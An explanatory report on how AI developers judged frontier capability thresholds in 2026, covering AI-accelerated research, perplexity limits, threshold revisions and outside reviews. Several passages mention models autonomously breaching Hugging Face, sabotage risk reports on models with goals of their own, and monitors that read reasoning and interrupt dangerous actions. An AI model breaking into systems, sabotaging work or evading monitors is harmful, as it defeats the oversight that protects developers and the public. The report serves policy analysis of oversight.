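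Better training data also counts as an efficiency gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements made training 12.0 times as efficient, and model improvements made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year, compared with 3 times each year in Anthropic's example. The experiment used small training runs and fairly easy benchmarks, so the rate at a leading company could be very different.

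Efficiency would be a poor way to detect a modest speedup because its baseline is so uncertain. The earlier estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly growth of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Yearly growth of 5-fold might therefore be normal, although 27-fold would clearly be unusual.

### Was it AI that sped things up?

Applying Anthropic's threshold requires separating the effect of automation from the effects of more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Growth in these resources does not by itself explain an acceleration. If computing power tripled every year before and still does, that growth is already part of the normal rate of progress. The effects are harder to separate when a resource started to grow faster at the same time as AI became more useful.

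*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR checked whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration and was confident that it did not. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

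That percentage matters a great deal, because Anthropic's policy also requires double the rate it would expect without AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and double that is 2.4. If the 80% share stayed the same, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to qualify. This is within METR's range of uncertainty but above its central estimate. (Anthropic would also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.)

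The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited that speedup to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show a similar change in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

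This fits METR's view that other causes played a part in late 2025. A one-time change of method should leave a steeper but fairly straight line, as it did at OpenAI, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if better AI is speeding up the research that produces the next AI. One year of data is not enough to tell which is happening.

If AI did cause most of the speedup, that is also evidence about how much limited computing power slows research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly 2-fold speedup from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold research back. The speedup doesn't rule out a shortage holding research back later, when AI labour is more plentiful.

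The cause of faster progress matters less to someone who wants to know how soon dangerous models will arrive. Kwa considers a case in which computing power grows 8-fold over two years while AI makes staff 3.5 times as productive. Research would then go about 5.1 times as fast, although AI alone would only just have doubled its speed.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on surveys or benchmarks (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI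 models*). Pachocki did not specify where the first limit should be.

To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability *p* of the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

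perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct token a 50% chance every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. OpenAI publishes the loss, also called log-perplexity. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the test text is OpenAI's internal source code.

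overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

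*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take about five or six months at the newer rate and roughly three years at the older one.

This does not mean that AI progress is seven times as fast, since nobody knows how much ability a given fall in loss produces. The cause is also disputed. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The sudden drop in loss could be two years of delayed progress arriving together. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a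 concern that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement error, but doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

#### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity tracks pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. In Anthropic's reply to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But figures from the reply, given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show that models with almost the same loss can have very different abilities.

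| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss can also shift without a matching shift in capability, as in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

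A limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for closed models under a limit. Kaplan warns that a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, and prefers to combine several measures, including one of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also allows for "other measurements", so Kaplan and Pachocki disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

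#### Comparing companies

Perplexity figures from different companies are not directly comparable, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

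Differences in the test text are harder to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as a result, only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A shared test set would help, but a company whose training data resembled it would get a better score without having a more capable model, and a public test set could leak into training data.

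Perplexity can also be low when a model makes important mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of models, a model that is confidently correct on some sufficiently long text will probably get certain other texts wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. Perplexity is based on an average over many tokens, so getting one crucial token wrong may barely change it.

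#### Perplexity and autonomy

A perplexity test doesn't require a model to pursue a goal, use a tool or recover from an error. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that the score therefore doesn't indicate how an agent would behave with access to real systems, and that limits should instead depend on tests of task completion and safe behaviour. A company could turn the same pretrained model into a simple chatbot or an agent that works for days, and the pretraining score would be identical.

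The score can still serve as an early warning because a developer can measure it before the later training that turns a model into an agent. An unusually large fall in loss would be a good reason to start autonomy tests sooner and prepare stronger safeguards. There would be much weaker reason to delay either step after a small fall, since o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with about the same loss.

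## How developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy, make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A score rarely settles the question, so their decision depends heavily on the policy's rules for unclear evidence.

### Ruling out a threshold with an easier test

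In 2024, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or to dramatically accelerate progress. The company could show with fairly little effort that a model was below this threshold by testing for an easier "checkpoint", the ability to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2024). A model that could not do these tasks could hardly do a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic treated failure at the checkpoint as enough to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

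If a model passed, Anthropic had to test for the threshold itself and specify the necessary safeguards in more detail, but a pass did not show that the model had reached the threshold. The method could also miss a model that sped up research by suggesting better experiments while people wrote the code. This was very unlikely in 2024, when models were much better at short coding tasks than at research judgment.

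Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if it showed that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold. It had to identify the likely routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant capabilities, and show that people with realistic resources could not get better results from the model than the tests did. It also had to forecast whether further training would change the results before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show this, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

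The checkpoint was useful for only about a year. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. This is a lower standard than handling a wide range of tasks, but Anthropic could no longer count on its models failing.

### After the checkpoint

For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied heavily on its staff's judgment of whether each model could replace a junior researcher. It concluded that neither had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective.

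Anthropic did not want to rely on those judgments alone, so when it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine how a model with goals of its own could contribute to a catastrophe, and what would prevent it. Anthropic had already done a practice report on the models it was offering in summer 2025, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

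The promise made the decision about whether the threshold had been crossed less important. Under the policy at the time, crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals, and the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 explained much of this. But the report would not have helped with the other danger, that AI research might go too fast for anyone to oversee.

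Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 ruling, Anthropic replaced the junior researcher threshold, so its later rulings concern the pace of AI progress or the replacement of its whole research staff.

| Date in 2026 | Model or report | Anthropic's ruling | Outside opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the junior researcher threshold | METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
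| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Well below human engineers, and improving at the expected rate | METR's tests were consistent with this |
| August | Second Risk Report | Risk low; research much faster, but less than twice as fast | METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Risk low; well below human researchers and engineers | – |
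| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not crossed | Critics disagreed |

The comparison with human engineers, which Anthropic used in June and repeated in September, applies only to the condition about replacing staff. Either condition is enough to cross the threshold, and a model could double the pace of research while remaining a much worse researcher than the people using it. The June statement that the model was on the expected trend is more relevant to the pace of progress, but a trend can be speeding up.

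#### The August ruling

Anthropic's August 2026 decision was the closest. By then, its best task-based tests were saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version of the report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

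METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

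Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that its models were unlikely to reach the threshold, so this much doubt would probably have counted as a crossing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead counts the threshold as met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. If Anthropic is uncertain, it can therefore truthfully report that it has not determined this. This change in the burden of proof may matter as much as any change in the threshold's wording.

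#### The November ruling

The dispute intensified in November. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic made the statement in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra, who wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen METR's redacted evidence, concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

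Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, and ruled that they had not triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected because METR had estimated only days earlier that progress had become about twice as fast. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's rulings on biology and misalignment, and thought that most such decisions turn out well, but described the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes".

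Anthropic's decision is defensible on a strict reading of the policy, because a twofold speedup is not enough if some of it would have happened without AI. But an expected doubling also counts under the policy, and the S-1 filing makes it harder to argue that Anthropic doesn't expect one. The filing isn't conclusive, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen.

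By contrast, OpenAI's latest decision on research automation, in November, placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement. High requires a model to be as useful as a good assistant, which is a much lower standard than Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace of progress. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models are better at research than Anthropic's.

### The argument over vague thresholds

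Anthropic says it has not set fixed tests because the science is too young. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its most accurate tests also change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A fixed test might miss a new danger or raise a false alarm.

Anthropic's early numbers support this argument. The company dropped its 2023 pass mark for replication within about a year, and the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint stopped being informative almost as quickly. A company permanently committed to either number would now be measuring the wrong thing.

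Critics reply that the people who interpret a vague threshold have a large financial interest in the answer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's use of the phrase "strong argument" in place of fixed requirements. Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can probably convince itself that it is. Mowshowitz asks whether readers who trust Anthropic with this decision would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with it. But Mowshowitz acknowledges that the obvious alternative, a government veto over releases, is also dangerous because the government could use it as leverage for other purposes.

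A vague threshold may also be impossible to cross in practice. If nobody has named a result that would count as a crossing, the company can treat each new score as a modest increase on the last. Mowshowitz raises this problem about the biology tests on Mythos 5.2, where the scores went up and Anthropic did not explain what score would cross the threshold.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because a company could define a threshold in words and write down, before each round of tests, which results would change its decision. This would let it improve the tests from one model to the next, but would prevent it from deciding what a score meant after seeing it. OpenAI came close to this when it set an indicative threshold for its research debugging test, although it could still weigh the score against other evidence.

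### What the record shows

Anthropic's first policy set deadlines and numerical margins and named specific tasks. After a year, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of these requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The other two lapses concerned basic elicitation and the sixfold safety margin.

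Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. It then relaxed several of the rules. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts, and dropped the requirement to name its tests in advance.

Supporters of flexibility can point out that the rushed deadline made the tests worse and that nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. But outsiders could judge the lapses only because the rules were exact. They would find it much harder to show that Anthropic had broken a promise to make informal forecasts, so a shorter list of lapses under the newer policy would be weak evidence of better compliance.

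Google DeepMind's alert thresholds raise a similar problem, because the company can move one after a model reaches it. This is sensible if a closer look shows that the alert came too early, since an alert that every new model triggers is useless. But if the company moves the threshold whenever a model reaches it, the alert never leads to anything.

#### Revisions near the line

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research three times in 2026, each time making it harder to cross. The first revision came just after the company had admitted that it was getting hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold. The last took effect on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold.

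This pattern would be expected if Anthropic were changing the threshold to avoid crossing it, but also if it had always meant the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and kept finding cases the wording covered by mistake. Anthropic gives the second explanation, and its published reasons are consistent from one revision to the next. But it also acknowledges in the policy that "it may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, and by July it had not added one for AI research.

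Other evidence counts against deliberate gaming. Anthropic volunteered the sabotage reports and gave METR access to evidence that weakened the company's own ruling. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. If Anthropic mainly wanted to look safe, it would probably have withheld some of this.

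In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He expects the same company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically has not. This discretion may lead to reasonable decisions as long as the company recognises danger, but it also means that the threshold adds little to the judgment of the people in charge.

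The most useful evidence for distinguishing gaming from honest revision would be dated internal records, which would show whether staff proposed a change before or after they saw the results it affected. The direction of the changes is also evidence, because honest corrections should sometimes make a threshold easier to cross. A long series of changes that all raise the threshold is suspicious even if each one has a good explanation, but three changes are too few to settle the question.

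Companies could also keep reporting against the old threshold for a year after replacing it. If Anthropic did this, readers could see whether Mythos 5.2 would have counted as a junior researcher, and judge whether the new wording had changed the outcome. An honest company would lose little and might even benefit, because outsiders would no longer have to guess at its motives.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity ruling

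OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity also has no numerical score, but it changed what the company did in August 2026. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

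#### The July dispute

The first argument over this threshold was about the models behind the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that several critics thought these models had already reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria, and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, reached the same conclusion from "a plain reading" of them.

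Johnson also noted that OpenAI could dispute this by arguing that the previously unknown flaws the models used may not have been the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system. That argument would work only against the criterion about finding flaws. To reject the criterion about planning an attack, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well protected or that the strategy was not new.

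OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2026, says the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It does not name the unreleased model or explain why the breach fell short of Critical.

A related dispute shows that the choice of safeguards can depend on an unmeasured kind of autonomy. In February, critics accused OpenAI of skipping protections against misalignment that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. But OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so outsiders had no standard for checking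 this claim. Johnson argued in July that models that had worked on their own for days clearly had long-range autonomy.

#### Astra

OpenAI handled Astra, which had not taken part in the breach, differently. The August 7 announcement came a day after the company concluded from preliminary tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. Monitors read the model's written reasoning and could interrupt dangerous actions. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold.

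In August, OpenAI took the important step of treating its own uncertainty as a reason to act. Anthropic published its Risk Report a week later. It had privately found it plausible that progress had more than doubled, but it did not treat that uncertainty as meaning its threshold had been crossed. Both companies' thresholds leave room for judgment, so vagueness alone can't explain the difference.

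Part of the explanation is that testers can watch a model break into a hardened system, but they have to estimate the pace of research from a few models and a disputed baseline. OpenAI was also under intense public pressure after the Hugging Face breach, and a second incident would have been disastrous for it. The ruling also had a possible upside, because declaring a model exceptionally good at cybersecurity may attract customers who want to defend their systems. A company would find it harder to use the loss of control over its own research as a selling point.

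The August pause was also narrower than the halt in development that the framework describes for Critical, because work that already met the new security requirements could continue. This did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, since the company had not yet declared the threshold met. But "the threshold did bind" here means that OpenAI restricted the model, not that it stopped developing it.

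### Checks by outsiders

METR has reviewed Anthropic's decisions more often than any other outside organization named in the company's publications on this subject, and its reviews have found errors. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February Risk Report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public text to change to match the later one.

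These checks usually come late. METR published its review of the February Risk Report in May and its review of the August report in November, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and four days before it released Fable 5.2. A finding that the July models might have crossed the threshold could no longer affect how Anthropic used them in the summer.

Reviewers' terms of access vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November assessment of research speed, METR saw far more internal data and could disclose when a redaction affected its findings. But it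 worked from records and interviews, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic argues that publishing the redacted evidence would speed up competitors. If so, publishing it could worsen the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. A regulator or a second evaluator could still examine the evidence in private.

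Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it wrongly decided that a model had not, the policy would not require the review most likely to catch the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board, can close this gap by requesting a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also arranged reviews that its policy did not require. The August *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but is not an independent check on Claude.

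#### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not specify what the thresholds should be, so a developer can comply with the law while using a vague threshold, as long as it describes the threshold accurately and follows its framework.

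New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors could check the dates of internal results and revisions, which outsiders currently can't verify.

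Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for measurable levels of risk defined by what a model can do. This is stricter than California's requirement, and a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration" would not meet it without further definition. Companies can use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable for a particular risk.

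These laws may not apply directly to the thresholds that have caused the disputes. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate framework for California and the EU. An auditor who checks only the compliance document might find nothing wrong even if the company had ignored its better-known policy. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, but none of the American laws gives anyone outside the company the power to rule that a model has crossed the company's own threshold.
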